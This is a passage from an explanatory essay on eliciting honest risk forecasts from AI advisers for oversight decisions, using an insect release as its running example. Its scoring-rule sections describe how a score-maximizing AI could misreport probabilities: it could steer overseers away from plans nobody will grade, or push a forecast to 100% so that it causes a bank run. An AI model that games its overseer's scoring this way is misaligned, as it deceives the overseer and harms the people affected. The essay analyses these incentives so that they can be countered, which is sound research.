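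This requires a decision that varies with the probability, such as how many insects to release in a trial. A choice between approval and refusal is too coarse, because the overseer would refuse at a risk of either 2% or 40%. The overseer must also be able to measure the benefit, which for effects in year thirty again means waiting until then.

If the range comes from two rival ecological models, there is a simpler option. The overseer can ask for a forecast under each model and later grade only the forecast for the model that turns out to be right. This works because the AI's reports can't affect which model is right. It fails if the forecasts depend on what the overseer decides.

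### Plans that nobody tries

Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 60% and plan B with probability 10%. The overseer picks whichever plan the AI rates higher and can grade only the forecast for that plan. If the AI is honest, the overseer picks A, and the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI puts A at 5% and B at 10%, the overseer picks B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The AI isn't penalized for lying about A because nobody tries A, but the lie lowers the chance of success from 60% to 10%.

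The AI gains because even an honest forecaster scores worse on uncertain outcomes than on predictable ones. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that if the overseer always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably make the AI honest about the best plan.

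Markets have the same weakness. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that traders bet on the results of each option, and that bets on unchosen options be canceled. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

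When the overseer must approve or refuse a single plan, a constant added to the score for approved plans can determine whether the AI understates or overstates the risk. Suppose the overseer approves plans with a reported risk of 1% or less. If the AI scores 1 minus its Brier loss on approved plans and 0 on refused ones, an AI that believes the risk is 5% gets 0 for reporting honestly but can expect about 0.95 for reporting 1%. Without the added 1, approved plans bring a penalty and refused plans still score 0, so an AI that believes the risk is 0.5% does better by reporting 2% and having the plan refused.

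*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several ways to stop the advice from determining what the overseer can grade. It treats them as interchangeable, but some have much greater drawbacks than others.

Chen and colleagues have the overseer choose a plan at random, giving every plan some chance of being picked, and divide the AI's score by the probability of picking that plan. If the overseer picks A 90% of the time and B 10%, the AI's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.24/0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09/0.1 = 0.33. Any other split gives the same total, so the AI gains nothing by making A sound worse. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

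They also prove that a market can't give strict incentives for honesty unless every option, even a bad one, has at least a tiny chance of being chosen. If an insect release has a 50% risk of permanent damage, approving it just 1% of the time loses 4.9 units on average. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to carrying out a bad plan when it is randomly chosen, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Random choice is better suited to small, reversible decisions.

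In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the AI adviser a share in the results. An AI that gains when the overseer gains will recommend A. If the overseer also offers extra shares at rising prices, the AI will buy until the price reaches what it expects a share to be worth, so the price at which it stops reveals the plan's expected value.

However, they prove that a scheme that rewards good recommendations can't also give a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended plan's outcome beyond its expected value. A plan that is certain to yield 5 units has the same expected value as an insect release with a 0.5% risk of lasting damage, since 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 990 = 5. The AI would buy the same number of shares in either case, so the overseer would learn nothing about the risk of disaster. The overseer also has to assign a numerical value to every outcome.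 The scheme gives the AI a stake in what happens, and possibly in how the overseer measures it.

An overseer could split the job between two AIs, rewarding one for the results of its recommendation and the other for its forecast, using a proper scoring rule. This keeps the forecaster honest only if the overseer follows the recommendation whatever the forecast. If the overseer vetoes plans because of the forecast, the forecaster has the same influence over the decision as a single AI doing both jobs.

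Hudson has two AIs compete and scores each on its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the overseer toward a predictable plan then helps both equally, so neither gains. Suppose both give plan A a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. If one switches to the truth and the overseer uses the higher estimate for each plan, the overseer picks A. The honest AI's expected loss, measured as squared error, is 0.24 and the other's is 0.24 + 0.55² ≈ 0.54, so switching raises the honest AI's score by about 0.30. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the overseer picks the best plan and both AIs are honest about it. In a simple simulated setting, training also removed manipulation that the models had already learned.

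The basic proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities. Using the more favorable estimate also means ignoring a warning from only one AI, which is uncomfortable for an overseer worried about disasters. If there are exactly two AIs and the overseer's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, the overseer can use the average of their estimates instead.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* proposes grading forecasts of an observable proxy for each plan's results.

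As this 2023 paper explains, the overseer can then pick the best-looking plan every time, because the choice no longer affects the grading. For the insect, the stand-in could be a caged trial that the overseer runs before deciding. This is much safer than approving dangerous plans at random, and it gives results sooner, but claims about how the cage results relate to the insect's effects in year thirty still go ungraded.

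### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also alter its own outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the AI publishes a probability *q*, the true probability becomes

*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9)

Publishing a forecast of 30% makes the true figure about 25%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as it appears. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% remain correct once readers have seen them. Mathematicians call such values fixed points.

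Bengio and colleagues use the same idea as a condition on what an AI system should release:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here *Q* is the AI's probability for the event *y* given the information *x*, and "do" means that the AI treats the release as an action with effects, not as new evidence. The released forecast must equal what the AI predicts given that this forecast is released.

A proper score doesn't ensure that the AI meets this condition. In the bank example, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected Brier loss of 0.09. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which makes a run about 95% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.054. An AI trained to maximize its score would therefore have a reason to cause the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme. In their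 simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

They also show that for yes-or-no questions, a specially designed score can make the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously, as if a forecaster stood to earn millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can achieve this in general.

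A more practical method is to hold readers' reactions fixed while correcting the forecast, then update the reactions and repeat. A forecast that starts at 30% ends at 10%, and one that starts at 70% ends at 90%. The AI ends up honest without having picked the outcome to improve its score, but the starting point determines whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues would have separate code choose between the two forecasts, using explicit criteria that people can inspect. This seems right, since the forecasts are equally honest and the choice between them is about what should happen to the bank.

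Sometimes no fixed point exists. Suppose the overseer asks, "Will this insect do lasting damage?", and approves the release only if the answer is 1% or less. If the true risk after a release is 5%, any answer up to 1% leads to approval and is too low. Any higher answer leads to refusal, so the insect does no damage and the answer is too high. A fixed point always exists if the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast, but here it jumps at the approval threshold. When there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues suggest reporting the forecast that comes closest to meeting the fixed-point condition. Their system can also withhold a forecast.

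The overseer can avoid this trap by asking, "If we release the insect, will it do lasting damage?" The AI can answer 5% whether or not the overseer then approves. But the forecast is conditional on the release, so nobody can grade it if the overseer refuses. Other people's reactions to the forecast may also change the risk. For example, a neighboring state might read it and start culling the insects at its border. The AI has to allow for such reactions before it answers.

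## Do present models admit what they do not know, and do people read their answers correctly?

A scoring rule can reward honesty, but a model may not respond to the incentive, and an overseer may misread an honest answer. Researchers tested for both problems in 2025 and 2026, mostly with quiz questions and often with models much weaker than today's best.

### Telling a model when to abstain

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether small open models follow the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state with each question. It put short factual questions to 12 models, taken from three training stages of four systems with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

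At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%. The line raised abstention almost regardless of the threshold, so the increase does not show that the models became more cautious. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a stricter threshold should never lead to more answers. Wording had a much larger effect, with two paraphrases of the same 75% rule producing abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

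To check whether the models just couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answers and told them the probability that each was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to estimate their own chances of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

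More capable models do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Usable confidence, wrongly applied

A model can fail to follow a confidence threshold even if it has a good sense of when it is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to pick an answer. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the options, after rescaling those probabilities to match its accuracy on separate questions.

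They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them and answered 69% of the rest correctly, up from 64% when it had to answer every question. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would skip, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor they tested.

To show that confidence affects whether a model abstains, they intervened inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished its confident answers from its unconfident ones, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

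Finally, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold *T*, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Leaving aside a correction for difficulty, GPT-4o was as likely as not to abstain when

*T* = 1.80 × *C* − 97.6

where *C* is its confidence in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch at *T* = *C*. For *C* = 80 the formula gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o skipped half of such questions when it should have answered all of them. By the same formula, a stated threshold of 50% works like one of 82%, and at a stated threshold of 90% the model would usually abstain even if it were certain. The switch was also gradual. At 80% confidence, the fitted model still abstains about a quarter of the time when the threshold is only 10%.

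GPT-4o's value was 1.80, whereas a model that weighted its confidence and the threshold equally would have a value of 1. DeepSeek came close to that with 1.05, while Qwen 80B had 1.49 and Gemma 0.66. With the prompt wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers had to rewrite the prompt to get useful data.

To follow an instruction to answer only above a given confidence level, a model must estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the stated level. Training that improves the estimate needn't improve the comparison. It may also leave the model with a general tendency to answer or to abstain, which a number in the prompt only partly overrides. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions were not equally bad, but they don't know whether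 this comes from training.

Suppose an overseer tells an AI to answer "no lasting damage" only if it is at least 99% sure. If the AI ignores the threshold, as most of the models Moon tested did, it might give that answer at 60% confidence, and the overseer might approve a dangerous release. If it is as reluctant to answer as GPT-4o, it may say "I don't know" about an insect that is almost certainly harmless, and the overseer may pay for an unnecessary trial. The overseer would be safer asking the AI for a probability and applying the threshold outside the model.

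### Filters added afterwards

Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training a model to abstain, using Qwen3-14B, 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA collection, and thresholds of 65% and 85%. Their basic filter prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true, takes the probability it gives to "true", and corrects that probability using 500 graded answers. The system shows an answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold. For a better filter, they trained an add-on to recognize correct answers from 8,000 graded examples. They also trained four versions of the model itself by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for answering and abstaining at the right times.

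The table gives averages over the two thresholds, including results on 500 questions from a second collection, NQ-Open.

| Method | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers wrong | NQ-Open: questions answered | NQ-Open: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
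| Basic filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the trained filter let through more answers than the basic one, and fewer of them were wrong. Comparisons among the four reinforcement-learning versions were inconclusive because the differences changed direction from one training run to the next. One obstacle is that this kind of training compares several responses to the same question, so if none of them is "I don't know", a higher threshold lowers all their scores equally and the model learns nothing about when to abstain.

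Terven and colleagues calibrated the filters only on TriviaQA, and on NQ-Open even the trained filter scored worse than always abstaining. Moon found that, at a threshold of 75%, a filter calibrated on TriviaQA answered 29% of the questions in another collection, PopQA, and also did worse than always abstaining. Anyone building a filter for thirty-year forecasts would also have to calibrate it on other questions.

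Filtering out low-confidence answers also discards correct ones, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most results for this separation on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one of its examples, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

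### From quiz questions to plans

All these tests use questions with known answers, such as who won a certain award in 2010, so researchers can grade a model's answer at once. They can't do that when the question is what an insect will be eating in thirty years, because nobody knows yet.

The failure to obey thresholds probably carries over to long-range forecasts, because it doesn't depend much on the subject of the question. If a model can't apply "answer only if you are 90% sure" to film trivia, we have little reason to trust it to do so with ecology. The calibration is much less likely to carry over. A filter for trivia may learn to recognize half-remembered facts, such as the details of an obscure person's life, but a long-range forecast can be wrong even if it rests entirely on well-known facts.

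Forecasting tests come closer. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no access to news or search. On the questions that closed after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting the overall frequency of yes answers would have scored 0.216, so the models' error was only 11% to 15% lower. Li and colleagues list training data running past June 2025 for three of these models, so that data may have included some of the answers. But the fourth model, Opus 4.1, had the best score, and its data probably ended in March 2025. The result mainly shows how little a model can forecast from memory alone. These models are at least a year old, and the systems that now rival the best human forecasters can look things up.

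*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Only the Claude models seemed to become less overconfident as they became more capable.

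*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports similar overconfidence on tasks with many steps. Models' estimates were less well calibrated after they saw a proposed solution than before they started. An overseer may therefore get a worse estimate by asking an AI to review its own finished plan than by asking before it starts.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can tell easier tasks from harder ones and whether it can tell which attempts at the same task will fail, since a single score can confuse the two skills. Agents built on two Qwen2.5 models attempted household tasks in a text simulation and stated their confidence at each step. Their confidence separated easier tasks from harder ones fairly well, scoring 0.88 for one model and 0.74 for the other. Among repeated attempts at the same task, confidence at the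 first step scored only 0.53 and 0.40, so it gave no useful warning of which attempts would fail. Confidence over all steps scored 0.65 for both models, lower than the 0.75 and 0.68 achieved by counting the steps taken. An overseer could learn from an AI like this that insect releases are riskier than crop rotation, but not whether a particular release will go wrong.

### What readers think a model knows

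Even if an AI's confidence is well calibrated, the overseer has to infer it from the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information fails to reach readers. Their 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, without seeing the models' internal confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

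That internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. When the researchers varied the length, readers of long explanations scored 0.54, and those who saw just the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" scored 0.57, too small a difference to be evidence of an effect.

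An AI's answer can also lead people to set aside their own doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and lowered their share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

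Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. When they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, against 41% for those without. The AI always offered an answer, so the experiments don't show how people react when an AI answers "I don't know". They suggest that a confident guess from an AI could stop an overseer from noticing that nobody knows the answer. It might help if overseers wrote down their own estimate before reading the AI's, but the experiments didn't test that.

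People sometimes trust AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by copying it. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

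### Which presentations help

The simplest remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues wrote versions of each explanation that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the more confident versions more. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although a gap remained. Readers' own answers didn't improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. But an overseer who recognizes a doubtful forecast can refuse the plan or order a trial without knowing the right answer.

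*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports the largest measured benefit. In its puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the messages also included a precise description of the chosen piece and, where the choice was wrong, an expression of doubt, people accepted only 36% of wrong choices and still accepted 74% of right ones.

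This is close to a best case, because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to place the same expressions of doubt, people deferred to the doubts but did not make better decisions. That uncertainty scored only about 0.55 at separating right choices from wrong ones. The model's uncertainty rose when instructions were vague but hardly changed when the set contained look-alike pieces, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. An overseer could face the same problem if an AI expresses doubt about a vaguely worded plan but not about a native beetle that it has mistaken for the pest.

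The models also rarely expressed doubt without being asked. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Asking them directly for probabilities worked better than inferring confidence from their actions, which gave an average of 97% when only 53% of the choices were right.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer medical questions with an AI that was wrong half the time. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw shading on individual words. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them check outside sources less. None of the three reliably improved accuracy, but the single score made people less sure of their own answers without discouraging them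 from checking.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explaining an AI's uncertainty had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions. The AI's level of certainty had a small effect, with average confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't.

Phrasing can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. But words convey probabilities less precisely than numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how language models interpret probability words with the results of 20 studies of people. The models broadly agreed with people but took the words to mean somewhat higher probabilities, and they varied most over "possible". If a model also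 uses the words with these higher meanings, it might call a 20% risk "unlikely" and the overseer might take that to mean 15%. Giving the number avoids this misunderstanding, and the model can still add a plain phrase such as "I am not sure".

People can also learn to correct for errors in an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and told them after each judgment whether they were correct. At the start, people treated a stated 50% as if it meant about 65%. With an overconfident AI, they improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of people never learned to use it well.

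An overseer could practice like this on first-season forecasts and learn, for example, that events the AI calls 90% likely happen about 75% of the time. But the same correction may be too small for forecasts about year thirty, or even in the wrong direction.

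## How high a probability of harm should an overseer accept?

Suppose the overseer has one trustworthy estimate of the probability *p* that a plan will do lasting damage. Whether *p* is low enough to approve the plan depends on how bad the damage would be, how much good the plan would otherwise do, and what will happen if the overseer refuses.

### The break-even probability

Let *B* be the benefit if the plan goes well and *L* the loss if it does the damage. If refusing is worth 0, approving is better when

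(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* > 0

which simplifies to *p* < *p*\*, where

*p*\* = *B*/(*B* + *L*)

For the insect, *p*\* is 10/(10 + 990), or 1%.

When *L* is much larger than *B*, making the damage ten times worse lowers the threshold about tenfold, so misjudging the damage by a factor of ten matters about as much as misjudging its probability by a factor of ten. Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing 990 is as bad as a certain loss of 9.9. An overseer who considers the 1% chance worse should use a larger *L*.

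### Referring doubtful plans

The overseer may have a third choice, such as sending the plan to a panel of ecologists. Compared with the right decision, approving a harmful release costs 990 and refusing a harmless one costs 10. Suppose the panel always finds the right answer and charges *c*. The average cost is then 990*p* for approving, 10(1 − *p*) for refusing, and *c* for referring. Referral is cheapest when

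*c*/990 < *p* < 1 − *c*/10

| Cost of referral | Approve if the risk is below | Refuse if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.51% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.91% | 10% |
| 9.9 or more | 1% | 1% |

The overseer should refer the plan if its probability of harm falls between the two limits. As the cost of referral rises, the range between the limits narrows around the old 1% threshold and finally disappears.

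*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the rule for machines that recognize patterns, such as printed letters. The machine should answer only if it is confident enough, as in the grading scheme of Kalai and colleagues. The overseer has two thresholds rather than Chow's one because a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal, while Chow treats all errors as equally bad.

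Real panels make mistakes, and these matter most at the upper end of the band. Suppose each referral lowers the payoff by 2, and the panel clears 10% of harmful plans and blocks 10% of harmless ones. Referral is then best only for risks between about 0.34% and 6.5%. Above 6.5%, the danger that the panel will clear a harmful plan outweighs the chance that it will approve a harmless one. The panel's time is also limited, so if an AI sends it thousands of plans, each referral effectively lowers the payoff by more, and the band should shrink.

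### When refusing is dangerous too

Refusing is not always safe. Suppose that without the insect, farmers will spray a new pesticide that has a 3% chance of doing equally bad damage. Refusing then has an expected value of −0.03 × 990 = −29.7, so approving is better as long as the insect's risk is below 3.97%. If *q* is the probability of the damage after a refusal, the threshold becomes

*p*\* = (*B* + *qL*)/(*B* + *L*)

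An overseer who kept to an absolute limit of 1% would refuse a release with a 2% risk. Refusing would raise the chance of damage from 2% to 3% and lose 19.7 units on average.

A limit on added risk avoids this mistake. Subtracting *q* from the threshold leaves (1 − *q*)*B*/(*B* + *L*), which is 1 percentage point if refusing is safe and 0.97 points if refusing carries a 3% risk, so the acceptable increase hardly changes while the baseline risk is low. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that the limit should be in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

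However, limits on added risk fail when several decision-makers each treat the others' risks as part of the baseline. Suppose two neighboring states both plan to release the insect, which will cross the border either way. Each can correctly say that its own release adds almost nothing to the risk, so both go ahead. The baseline can also rise with each approved plan. If ten plans in a row each carry an independent 0.9% risk, each stays within a limit of 1 percentage point, but together they bring the chance of damage to 8.6%. Koessler and colleagues warn that AI companies could behave recklessly in part because each expects its competitors to. They also find it unclear whether a company's baseline should include the AI systems it has already released.

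The AI developer Anthropic has moved from an absolute limit on risk toward a comparison with its competitors. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high but justifies going ahead by its own small contribution, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. When this argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report.

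Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore addresses both how much risk the company adds to that from other developers and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Answering the second question would reveal the problem with the two states' reasoning, but not what either state should do if the other really won't stop.

American nuclear regulators also look at both kinds of risk when a plant's owner proposes a change. According to lecture notes by Kadak (2008), they weigh the benefit of the change against the increase in risk. If the plant's chance of core damage may already exceed 1 in 10,000 per year, they also consider whether the owner could practicably lower it. An overseer could do the same with the insect. If the release carries a 3.5% risk and the pesticide 3%, the release is better, but both risks are high enough to justify looking for an alternative,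 such as sterile insects.

### Many small risks

An AI may propose thousands of plans. If 1,000 independent plans each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the total near 1%, the overseer could accept only about a 0.001% chance of disaster from each plan.

A 63% chance of disaster may be acceptable. If each disaster causes a loss of 990 units and leaves everything else as it was, the 1,000 plans together have an expected net gain of 9,000 units, and the overseer can keep using the 1% threshold for each plan. If one disaster would also destroy 9,000 units of benefits from later plans, *L* rises to 9,990 and the threshold falls to 0.1%. Accumulated risk matters most for harms that can happen only once because recovery is impossible.

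For such harms, the overseer can set a risk budget, a limit on the total risk from all plans over some period. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but a launch company that could easily reduce the danger from debris could now accept a little more from blast.

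Dividing a risk budget equally among plans would waste much of it. Suppose plan A produces 50 units of benefit and uses 0.5 percentage points of the budget, while plan B produces 10 units and uses 0.02 points. B produces 500 units per point and A only 100, so the overseer should approve B first even though A is the more valuable plan. The period the budget covers also matters, because a budget of 1% a year allows a 26% chance of disaster over thirty years.

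These calculations assume that the plans fail independently, but an AI may use the same ecological model for every release. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case each release has a 10% risk of disaster, and that otherwise the releases are safe. Each release still has a 0.1% risk overall, and the expected number of disasters among 1,000 releases is still one. But the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to about 1%, and if the model is wrong, there will be around 100 disasters.

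The chance of at least one disaster is never higher than the sum of the plans' separate risks, however they are correlated. A budget that adds up the risks therefore doesn't understate the chance of a disaster, but it doesn't account for how many could happen together. An overseer who could cope with one ruined ecosystem but not 100 needs a second limit on plans that depend on the same assumption. Waiting for the first failure won't help if the damage takes thirty years to appear, because all 1,000 releases may have gone ahead by then.

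### The plan that looks safest

Planning systems search through many options and present the best. They tend to overestimate the value of that option, even if their estimates are right on average, because the top option is often one whose estimate was too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. In the paper's simplest example, which the reference page *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The effect is smaller when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler found in 2007 that a simulation error had distorted some of the original figures, but this pattern remained after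 they corrected it.

The same thing happens with low estimates of risk. Suppose the base-10 logarithms of the true risks follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5, so a typical plan has a 1% risk and about two-thirds of plans lie between 0.3% and 3%. The AI's raw estimates have errors of the same size on the same scale. For one plan, the estimate is 0.01%, which is −4. Since plans vary as much as the estimates err, the best guess lies halfway between the estimate and the typical plan:

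(−4 + −2)/2 = −3

The adjusted median risk is 0.1%, ten times the raw estimate of 0.01%. The average risk, which the overseer needs for an expected-value calculation, is higher still at about 0.14%, because the plan might be much riskier than the median. If the approval threshold is 0.1%, the plan should not go ahead, even though its raw estimate was a tenth of the threshold. Only about one plan in 430 would get an estimate this low, but an AI that compares thousands of plans will find several.

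Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which combines each estimate with what is known about similar options. An AI that reports a full Bayesian probability has already made it. The AI takes into account how risky such plans usually are and how large its own errors tend to be, so it reports 0.14% from the start. Choosing the plan with the lowest reported risk then adds no bias, because the choice depends only on information the reports already reflect. An overseer who corrected the figure again would needlessly refuse good plans.

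An overseer who approves plans below a risk threshold needs the AI's forecasts to be accurate for those plans, not just on average across all plans. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 1% risk of disaster, but an AI puts half of them at 0.1% and half at 1.9%. Its forecasts add up to 10 expected disasters, which is the right number. If the overseer approves every plan with a forecast below 0.5%, the forecasts for the 500 approved plans add up to half a disaster, but the overseer should expect five.

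Calibration within each group of equal forecasts would solve this problem, but checking it at such low risks is almost impossible. Even 30,000 harmless plans in a row would barely be enough evidence against a risk above 0.01%. The Bayesian correction depends on the AI's beliefs about typical plans. But if the search reaches plans that have little in common with past ones, their typical risk may be much higher than 1%. The overseer should ask how many plans the AI compared, whether the reported figure already allows for the selection, and which past plans the AI treated as similar.

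### Limits for reactors, aircraft and factories

Regulators in several industries have written down how much risk they will accept, and the table lists some of their limits. The figures for aircraft and British reactors come from Koessler and colleagues, those for American reactors from What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, and the Dutch figures from Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations*.

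| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| US nuclear plants | Early death of someone within a mile | 1 in 2 million per year |
| Dutch facilities | Loss of life | 1 in a million per year if new, 1 in 100,000 if already existing |

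The American nuclear figure is a thousandth of the risk of accidental death that people already face. In Britain, the owner of a plant whose risk falls between the two limits must make that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This resembles the referral band, except that a risk in the middle leads to more safety work instead of another opinion.

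Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the annual probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. They also found that most regulators had apparently copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

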